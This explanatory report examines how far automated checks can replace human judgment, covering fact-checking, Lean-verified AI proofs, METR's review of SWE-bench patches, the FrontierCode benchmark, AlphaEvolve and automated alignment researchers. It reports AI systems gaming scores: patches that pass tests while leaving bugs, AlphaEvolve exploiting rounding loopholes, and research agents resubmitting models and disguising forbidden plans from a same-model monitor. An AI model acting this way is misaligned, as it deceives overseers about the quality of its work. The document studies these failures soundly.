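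A single claim can also need judgment before anyone can check it. Kekatos and colleagues use the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." If the unemployment rate went from 5.0 to 4.5 percent, it fell by 10%, but many readers would take the claim to mean a drop of ten percentage points. The calculation is easy once someone has chosen between these readings and decided which population, months and revision of the official figures the claim refers to.

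A logically sound claim can still mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a statement that tariffs for France will go up 10 percent. It follows that tariffs for France *or some other European countries* will go up 10 percent, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. But a reader of the longer version will think that other countries might face the increase, which nothing in the original statement supports.

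Chan and colleagues' remedy is to have a language model list the conclusions readers would probably draw from a claim, and then to check those too. The score falls with each conclusion the evidence doesn't support. For the newsletter, the list would presumably include "The shops closed because the bus moved", which the council's records could refute. They argue for this method but don't report a test of it. It would also need a model that reasons about a text the way people do, including making the same mistakes.

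### Selection, order, emphasis and fit

An accurate explanation needs at least four things besides true claims: a good selection of facts, a sensible order, the right emphasis, and a fit with what its reader already knows. A test can replace part of the judgment that each of these requires.

*Selection* is a problem for FActScore because a writer can raise the score by saying less. A newsletter that reported only the supermarket's opening would score 100 percent. As Liu and colleagues explain, some later measures also count how many of the expected facts a text includes, but then someone has to make a subjective choice about how many facts to expect or which ones to list. A list also rewards padding, as the medical rubrics did. A program can check whether a text mentions the supermarket, but someone first has to decide that the supermarket matters.

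*Order* is the easiest of the four to test. When a text recounts events, a program can use DoveScore's approach to compare the text's timeline with the source's. The test has to allow for flashbacks, which change the order of the telling but not the order of events. When a text teaches something, a program can check that the text defines each term before using it. But many orders will pass these tests, and some will be much harder to follow than others.

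A newsletter could also get the order right and then spend nine paragraphs on the bus and half a sentence on the supermarket. To test emphasis, someone could ask readers what the main cause was and compare their answers with the right one. That works if experts agree on the causes. If they disagree about how much the supermarket mattered, choosing the emphasis means taking a side.

*Fit* depends on the reader as well as the text. Residents who already blame the bus need to hear early that the shops closed before it moved, while newcomers may first need to know where Mill Street is. A program can count long words and unfamiliar terms, but those counts won't show what a reader wrongly believes. No version fits both groups perfectly, so the writer has to choose which group to write for.

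### Testing the readers instead of the text

All four can affect whether readers understand, so another option is to test the readers instead of checking the text. An examiner gives them new questions that the explanation should help them answer. Once someone has written the questions and a marking key, scoring needs no fresh judgment. This method still needs people, but they answer questions instead of judging the explanation.

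Education researchers do this with AI tutors. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in 2024 on an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints designed with teachers, and some with only their usual books and notes. Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot than with books and notes alone, and 127 percent higher with the tutor. All the students then took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the books-and-notes group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

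The practice problems and the exam both had exact marking schemes, but the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. Many students had apparently used it to get answers, which helped only while they had access to it. The students who had used the chatbot did not realise that they had learned less.

AI teaching can do much better than this. In 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues published a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, who learned one topic from an AI tutor and another in a class built around group activities. The median test gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. But the instructors had given the tutor worked solutions, and the two settings differed in too many ways to credit the result to better explanations alone.

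Reader tests are especially valuable because people are poor judges of how much an explanation has taught them. In a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, also with Harvard physics students, those who worked through problems in class learned more than those who heard a polished lecture, but felt that they had learned less. Raters who choose the explanation that feels clearer may reward the wrong one. Judging an explanation by how it feels is therefore hard to supervise, but a test can correct the judgment.

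The test has costs of its own. Suppose 60 percent of readers can answer a new question after reading one explanation and 65 percent can after reading another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

readers for each version. If the second figure were 80 percent, about 80 readers per version would be enough. Big improvements are therefore fairly cheap to confirm, but a model can write two slightly different explanations in seconds and it would take nearly 3,000 people to find out which is better. Here checking costs far more than producing. A researcher could use AI models as the readers, but would first have to show that explanations that help the models also help people.

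Someone must also choose the questions, and that choice determines what counts as understanding. A list of dates is enough to answer when the bus moved, but predicting whether a new bus would bring the shops back requires knowing the cause. A writer or model that learns the questions in advance can write the explanation as a set of answers to them, so examiners have to keep writing new ones. Still, a good set of hidden questions can test many explanations of the same subject, and writing it may take less judgment than reading and assessing every explanation.

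### Proofs without understanding

In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof perfectly. But David Hilbert's formal definition of one, which Nesterov recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), requires nothing of the reader.

The mathematician William Thurston thought this left out the main purpose of mathematics. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding, and that proofs are only one way to do it. He had learned this from his own work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved many theorems and published them in the usual dense style. Other mathematicians did not build on the results as he had hoped, and many left the field. When he later worked on another subject, he put much more effort into sharing his ways of thinking, and a community grew up around it.

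AI systems have made the gap much wider. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had produced with Claude. The hypothesis is a claim about how prime numbers are distributed, and it had been open for over 160 years. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a widely used proof checker. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations that support Lean and its library confirmed the result the day after its release. Alpöge released no readable paper, and the unpublished one is 60,000 pages long. At ten minutes a page, reading it would take about five years of full-time work.

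So mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet know why. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They add that human proofs often contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. A proof checker would reject many of these proofs, yet they can still teach an expert something. Whether Alpöge's code deserves the word "proof" seems to be just a matter of definition, but formal verification and insight can clearly each occur without the other.

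Some mathematicians want to follow the argument even when they don't doubt the result. Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until one has studied the proof (*Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Najib Idrissi uses language models a great deal in research and asks two or three of them to look for faults in any promising argument. Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter, and reads the argument critically next (*YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, 2026).

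As with Claude's proofs about software, people have to check the *statement* of a theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but it can accept a proof of a true statement that isn't the one the reader cares about. In October, OpenAI released a collection of 722 AI-written papers that included 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of those theorems, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

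Defenders of machine checking can reply that people then have more time for understanding. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) argues that Lean spares mathematicians from checking the same work repeatedly and lets them build on proofs by people they have never met. A verified proof also gives them something definite to explain, without the risk of spending a year on an argument that turns out to be wrong.

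One of OpenAI's October results, for example, was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had begun to explain the proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). They found that it connected existing concepts in ways nobody had noticed and needed no new ones. Two of these experts, the number theorists Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered some of the techniques it used. The explanation came quickly partly because these readers already knew so much. Most people would need a different explanation.

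Machines may be able to write those explanations too. In an October post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts. One of them presents a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. A colleague had asked Claude for a better-written version of that paper and got one, and the commentator wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Lean can't check whether the new version is clearer, but a mathematician could test this by giving each version to a different group of students and asking them to prove something similar.

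## Do designs and programs that pass every test still need judgment?

Engineering should be easier to divide up than explanation. Engineers routinely build machines from parts that different people designed and tested separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon gave a general reason why this works. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the elements inside each part affect one another strongly while the parts affect one another only weakly.

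Simon's example is a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room reach the same temperature in a few hours, but the rooms take days to even out. Someone predicting one room's temperature over an afternoon can therefore almost ignore the other rooms, and someone predicting it over a week needs only the average temperature of each neighbouring room.

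Simon also compared two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone rings. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins those into larger units, so an interruption ruins only the unit he is working on. With a 1 percent chance of interruption each time a part is added, Hora needs about 1,200 steps to finish a watch and Tempus needs about 2.3 million. Tested parts give engineers a similar advantage, because a problem with a train's brakes doesn't usually require redesigning the doors.

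### No part's test can check the boundaries

A designer has to decide where one part of a system ends and the next begins. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas divided a small program into modules in two ways. The program turns a list of titles into an alphabetical index, in which each title appears once under every word it contains. One version has a module for each step, such as reading the titles, rearranging the words and sorting the results. In the other, each module hides one design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores the titles.

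Both versions work, and Parnas pointed out that they could be identical in the form the computer runs. But changing how the program stores titles means editing every module in the first version and only one in the second. A test of the sorting module would pass in both. Parnas compared the versions by imagining changes and counting the modules each would affect. The counting is easy, but somebody has to guess which changes are likely.

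Boundaries between organisations can cause similar trouble. In 2014, France's railways found that new regional trains were too wide for about 1,300 platforms. The company that owned the tracks had supplied measurements from newer stations, and the train operator had ordered trains to fit them. Trimming the platforms cost about €50 million. Measuring the older platforms would have revealed the mistake, but testing the trains against their specification could not have. The transport minister blamed a 1997 reform that had put the tracks and the trains under separate companies.

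### Why engine makers understand parts they don't make

If engineers could get every boundary right in advance, a company could buy a component and test it on delivery without needing to know how it works. In *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001), Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt examined whether aircraft engine makers work this way. They studied the engine's control system, which regulates fuel flow among other things, as the industry changed from hydraulic and mechanical controls to digital electronics. The engine makers bought many of the system's components from suppliers but kept their own experts who understood them.

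Brusoni and colleagues give two reasons. The technologies in an engine advance at different speeds, so a new component can be poorly matched to older ones. A controller that reacts faster, for example, might be of little use until somebody improves the valves it operates. Components also interact in ways that nobody predicts when writing their specifications. Someone has to notice such problems and decide which part should change, and a person who knows only the specifications can't do that well.

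The study covers one industry, in which products are complicated and failures can kill people. In the computer industry, companies can sometimes manage with much less of this knowledge. In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark describe how IBM set fixed rules for connecting the parts of its System/360 computers, announced in 1964. Separate teams could then improve their own parts, and rival companies eventually sold disk drives that worked with IBM's machines. The people who wrote the rules had to understand the whole system, but everyone else could rely on their judgment for years. Designing a good interface takes a lot of judgment, but it can greatly reduce the judgment needed later, at least until a new technology doesn't fit it.

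### Deciding what to build

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of System/360, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that the hardest part of building software is deciding exactly what to build. He called this work, along with designing how the program's pieces fit together, *essential*, and called work such as expressing the design in a programming language *accidental*. If the essential work takes a tenth of the effort, eliminating all the accidental work makes the job only ten times faster. Brooks argued from long experience and did not measure how the effort divides between the two.

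AI systems have weakened part of this argument, because they now do a good deal of the design work that Brooks counted as essential. His point about customers has held up better. He thought customers could not specify a modern program completely and correctly until they had tried some versions of it, so he recommended building prototypes early. That is much easier now that AI systems can write code quickly. A customer can try five versions in an afternoon and say which is closest. This takes less skill than writing a specification, but the customer still has to judge the versions.

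Working out what people want is still hard for models too. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an announcement from Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin, lists three weaknesses that still force people to step in: inferring what the user intends, respecting constraints the user has not stated, and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail the review

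Software offers an unusually good way to measure the difference between passing a test and satisfying a person. Open-source projects publish their code, and anyone can propose a change, known as a *patch* or pull request. The project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the official version. A popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, replaces the maintainers with automated tests. Its 500 tasks come from problems that people reported in 12 open-source projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI.

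In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one works on Sphinx, a documentation tool, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025.

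The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and that the projects had merged in the past. They didn't know who or what had written any patch. They accepted only 68 percent of the human ones, so a strict maintainer might reject a perfectly good patch for reasons another maintainer would ignore. METR adjusted for this:

adjusted merge rate = share of attempts merged ÷ 0.68

If maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is therefore 50 percent. The adjusted rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated test score. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

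METR's averages imply that about 58 percent of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55 to 81 percent, which would put the gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted merge rate at about 16 to 30 points, a big difference even at the low end. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

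For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- The patch did not solve the problem, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- It was badly written, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

Only the last of these is mainly a matter of taste. If a patch breaks other code, the tests have a gap, and somebody could add a test to close it. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't solve the problem. Claude 4 Opus hardly improved the merge rate, but many more of its failures were working patches that were just badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on quality.

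METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally run, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the AI patches easier to accept.

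The study can't show whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, the merge rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4 points a year, with a very wide margin of error.

*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends that developers stop using the benchmark, which OpenAI created, because some of its tests are flawed and some of its answers have leaked into models' training data. The leak probably makes METR's gap look smaller than it was, because a model that had seen the project's own fix would tend to write something similar, and the maintainers would tend to like it.

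Newer models with more chances to revise have had similar trouble on harder problems. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious security flaws. In some trials the models could check their work with a validator and try again. Across all the trials, few patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without harming the rest of the program. The models often added code that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers work for 1Password, a security company, and expected poor results. They chose difficult flaws and deliberately gave the models incorrect or incomplete information in some trials, so the results provide little evidence about routine repairs.

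### Writing down what maintainers want

One response to METR's result is to write better checks. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how Cognition did this for 150 tasks. It recruited more than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects and asked them to write down what they would require before merging a patch. Each task took over 40 hours. The resulting checks go well beyond ordinary tests:

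| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | A program runs the maintainer's tests |
| A good solution passes even if it uses unexpected names | An AI model adapts the tests to the patch before a program runs them |
| The patch comes with meaningful tests | A program runs those tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| The patch breaks nothing and follows the formatting rules | A program runs the project's own tools |
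| The patch changes only what it needs to | A program checks which files changed and by how many lines, sometimes with help from an AI model |
| The code is readable and fits the project | An AI model compares the patch with written instructions |

The third check automates part of judging whether a test is any good, which seems to need an experienced programmer. It rejects any test that passes on the broken code, because such a test can't detect the problem. Nobody has to read the tests to do this, but the check doesn't prove that the remaining ones cover everything.

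Some criteria are *blockers*, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score for all the criteria it meets, including the blockers. Tidy code therefore can't make up for a program that doesn't work, whereas the plain sums in medical rubrics allowed that kind of trade-off.

In one task, a program prints warnings from many places, and the model has to send them all through a single new function. The maintainer requires the whole warning to go through the function, even when it is several lines long. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the error stream.

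A user would see no difference today, because the function also prints to the error stream. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a log file, only the first line of each long warning would go there, and the rest would still appear on the screen. As with Parnas's two indexes, both versions do the same thing until somebody wants a change. A test could catch this by redirecting the function's output and checking where each line goes, but someone would have to think of that change first.

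Researchers can also test whether code is easy to change by changing it repeatedly. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has coding agents work through tasks in repeated rounds, and it tracks wordiness and the decay of the code's structure as well as whether the program works. Quality problems accumulated over the rounds. This method turns part of a maintainer's judgment into a measurement, although the result still depends on which changes the researchers ask for.

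FrontierCode also tested the checks themselves. Each maintainer tried to pass them with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, then wrote a good solution that differed from the expected one to see if the checks would wrongly reject it. They also wrote four solutions of different quality and confirmed that the scores ranked them sensibly. Lu and colleagues report 81 percent fewer false positives than a rival benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and say that a project would approve any patch that meets the criteria. A good test of that claim would be to repeat METR's study with patches that pass FrontierCode, using maintainers who didn't help write the criteria.

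### How scores changed when the checks got stricter

Scores on FrontierCode rose quickly in 2026, but they are comparable only within one version. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3 percent on the original Main set, the 100 hardest tasks, and 46.5 percent on the Main set of version 1.1. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version also gives zero to attempts that used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up the solution.

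The 1.1 scores below for July come from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), those for September from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), and those for October from *FrontierCode 2.0*. The SWE models are Cognition's own.

| Model | Month | Version 1.1, Main set | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.6 | July | 9.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | July | 38.5% | – |
| SWE-1.7 | July | 42.3% | – |
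| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 46.5% | – |
| SWE-2 | September | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 54.6% | 45.5% |

On version 1.1, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.7. Cognition doesn't publish the tasks, so memorised answers probably don't explain the gain. The models seem to have become better at meeting maintainers' written standards without seeing them.

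Version 2.0 came out on 27 October with larger tasks and 43 percent more blockers per task. More blockers lower the scores even if the patches are just as good. For example, a patch with an independent 95 percent chance of passing each blocker has a 60 percent chance of passing all ten in one task but only a 49 percent chance of passing all fourteen in another. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If a task describes a bug in one piece of code and a similar piece has the same bug, the model should find and fix both without being told about the second.

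The harder version affected some models much more than others. Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, while SWE-2 scored 26 points lower. SWE-2 had been ahead of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon on version 1.1 but was behind both on 2.0. Larger tasks may simply expose differences that smaller ones don't. Cognition's training may also have prepared its model too specifically for the older kind of task, since Pan and colleagues explain that the company applies its principles of good engineering both in FrontierCode and in training. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

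Cognition has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents, so independent tests would be valuable. Still, it published results that ranked its model sixth out of eight on its own benchmark.

### Has the judgment gone, or only moved?

FrontierCode can be read as a success for the idea of splitting. Cognition turned maintainers' standards, which looked like a matter of taste, into criteria that programs and AI models can apply to any number of patches. Writing the standards down also seems to have improved the judgments. In 80 percent of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project had merged, often because reviewers had found subtle problems with the merged version. One automated audit found a security hole in a project's own code. A maintainer who reads a patch once might easily miss such problems, and METR's 68 percent suggests that quick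 verdicts aren't very consistent.

The other reading is that the judgment only moved from reviewing patches to writing checks. That saves work only if each set of checks is used on enough patches. Suppose a maintainer needs half an hour to review a patch. The 40 hours that went into one task would then be enough for 80 reviews. Cognition runs each model five times at every level of reasoning effort, so testing eight models at two levels produces 80 attempts, and every attempt after that saves half an hour of review. Training a model can take thousands of attempts at the same task, so the checks would save even more time there.

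But a project that wants to fix a bug needs only one good patch. Its maintainer can read three attempts in 90 minutes, so spending 40 hours on checks would be absurd. A team could write rougher checks for its own use in much less time, but bad patches would pass them more easily.

Some judgments can be reused even when every task is new. A rule about formatting or where tests belong applies to every patch a project receives, and requiring new tests to fail on the old code is a useful check for almost any bug fix. In Claude's software proofs, one definition of the no-crash property served for hundreds of programs. Other judgments apply to only one task. A model can follow a general rule to look for the same bug elsewhere, but to check that it found the other copies, somebody has to work out where they are, and do so again for the next bug.

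Models might also learn the judgment itself. If training on many written standards teaches a model what maintainers generally want, it could write good patches for tasks that have no checks, and maintainers would have to write checks only once. The scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the new tasks in version 2.0 are encouraging, though SWE-2's score is less so. Even the best model earned no more than half of the available marks, and a project would still need a way to tell which patches were bad.

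FrontierCode also starts after someone has made the decision Brooks considered hardest. In the task about warnings, the maintainer had already decided that the program needed a single function for them and that users should see warnings regardless of their settings. A model can satisfy every criterion even if nobody has asked whether those decisions were good.

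## How much of research can be turned into problems with a score?

In research, as in software, somebody first has to decide what is worth doing. Once people have chosen a question and a way to score the answer, AI systems can now do a lot of the remaining work. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where the score can simply be whether a proof is valid.

### Four thousand open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 open problems. It had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used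 about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. The model fully solved about 6 percent of all the problems it tried. That rate is low, but experts had been unable to solve some of these problems for over sixty years.

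Some of the proofs initially contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Leech and colleagues report repairs to 14 more papers, which they consider normal for new mathematics. None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code, while about 45 percent of the manuscripts did, according to Xena.

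People had already done part of the work before the model started, by choosing the problem. Most famous open problems are famous because mathematicians spent decades working out which questions were worth asking. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't judge whether the theorem is important.

People also have to check the formal statement, which can be much longer than the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, because Lean's main library, which human experts have checked, does not yet contain the necessary concepts.

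Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom has produced a machine-checked proof of it. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the theorem's statement, including the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The post says the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

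That is better evidence than it may sound, because many mistakes in the statement would make it impossible to prove. If the code described one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would reject every proof of it. Lean could still accept a proof if a definition were too broad.

After that, people have to read the results, since a machine-checked proof need not explain anything. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do new things with them, some of practical value. Aaronson acknowledges that people could also leave the understanding to AI models, but would prefer that people do it themselves.

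Organising mathematics for later use also takes judgment. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other experts on formal proof are generally optimistic about AI, but they worry about calls to translate all of mathematics into formal code as quickly as possible. They think that doing this badly would probably cause lasting damage. Lean could not detect that damage, because a badly organised library can consist entirely of valid proofs.

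Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, argues that OpenAI said too little about its method for others to tell whether the model is a step towards general intelligence or only exploits how easy mathematics is to verify. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the model can evidently write ordinary proofs too, but those are still mathematics. To learn whether the approach works elsewhere, researchers need other subjects where someone can define a score.

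### A person writes the score and a machine raises it

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on any problem whose solutions a program can score. A person supplies a simple starting program and a scoring function, and language models then propose changes to the program. The system runs and scores each new version, so nobody has to read the thousands that fail, and it bases further proposals on the better ones.

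AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method anyone had found since 1969. It also improved the rule that assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centres, recovering an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent.

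The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Tao reported that it was extremely good at finding loopholes in their scoring code. In one problem, they wanted a shape in which each corner was the same distance from four others. Their code allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost exactly the same place, where the differences in distance were within the allowed error. The team could prevent this with exact arithmetic, but writing a scoring function without loopholes took considerable effort.

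The mathematicians spotted that trick easily because they knew what a proper solution would look like. In the data centre example, Google could also measure whether the new rule freed up computers. Scores in AI safety are usually less clearly connected to what people care about, so AI safety is a harder test of how far this method can go.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported an experiment with ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, lying under pressure, inventing facts or helping with a disguised harmful request. Public benchmarks already measure all ten.

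For each kind, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain a small open model so that it behaved better. They worked in a loop:

1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research, looks at the other agents' results and proposes a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, before any results exist.
3. An AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions.
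4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for the other agents.

The search lasted up to 48 hours. For each of three to five benchmarks, the program measured how far the new model had moved from its original score towards a perfect one:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

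It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero overall, while one that closes 40 percent on all three scores 40 percent. An ordinary average would put the first method ahead, at 60 percent. Chen and colleagues thus avoided the trade-offs that the medical rubrics allowed.

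For all ten failures, scores rose on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to raise. Each failure also had a *held-out* benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the top method beat the original model on all ten. The researchers then audited the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke the bad behaviour. The retrained models did better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

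### What the human researchers added

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on a relevant failure. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the study team then tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both raised the score and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities.

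The comparison favored the agents, as the researchers say. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead is probably luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so being able to make many attempts is a practical advantage.

The study team also started 30 new runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But the agents in both groups had read a survey of published research, most of it written by people, so the result doesn't show that human ideas no longer matter for this kind of work. For the failure in which models agree with users' false beliefs, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on a single approach from a 2023 paper. When the team removed the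 literature survey from one run, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29 percent. People's ideas may have been helping all the runs, though a single comparison is only a hint.

People also did the work that made the scores meaningful. The researchers chose the ten failures and examined each candidate benchmark by hand, reading about 25 questions and 25 model responses. They checked that the marking was right, that the benchmark tested something different from the others, and that a bad response showed the intended failure and not just a confused model. Someone also had to notice that one benchmark was not enough, because when the agents tried to raise a single score, the improvement did not carry over to new situations.

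The scoring missed a likely decline in an ability that the agents were not trying to improve. To count as valid, a method had to leave the model's mathematics, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions reasonably intact. But the tests were small, and a method could usually pass unless it lowered a score by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass on its own, so the pattern appears only across all ten results. Ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for the tests' shared questions.

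A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, and the researchers excluded these. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer or made training data that imitated a benchmark. Cheating got a method into the top three only once, through resubmission. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, and might share their blind spots.

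In an earlier experiment with a similar division of labour, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents work on *weak-to-strong* training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's unreliable labels. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems that know more than they do. A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60 percent right, the well-trained strong model 90 percent and the new one 81 percent, the score is 70 percent. The agents scored 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for methods that human researchers had tuned for a week. But people had invented the score and decided that the task resembled the real problem closely enough to be worth studying.

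Chen and colleagues tested a case closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's alignment score on Petri to 65 percent, close to the 72 percent of the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri no longer provided an independent test.

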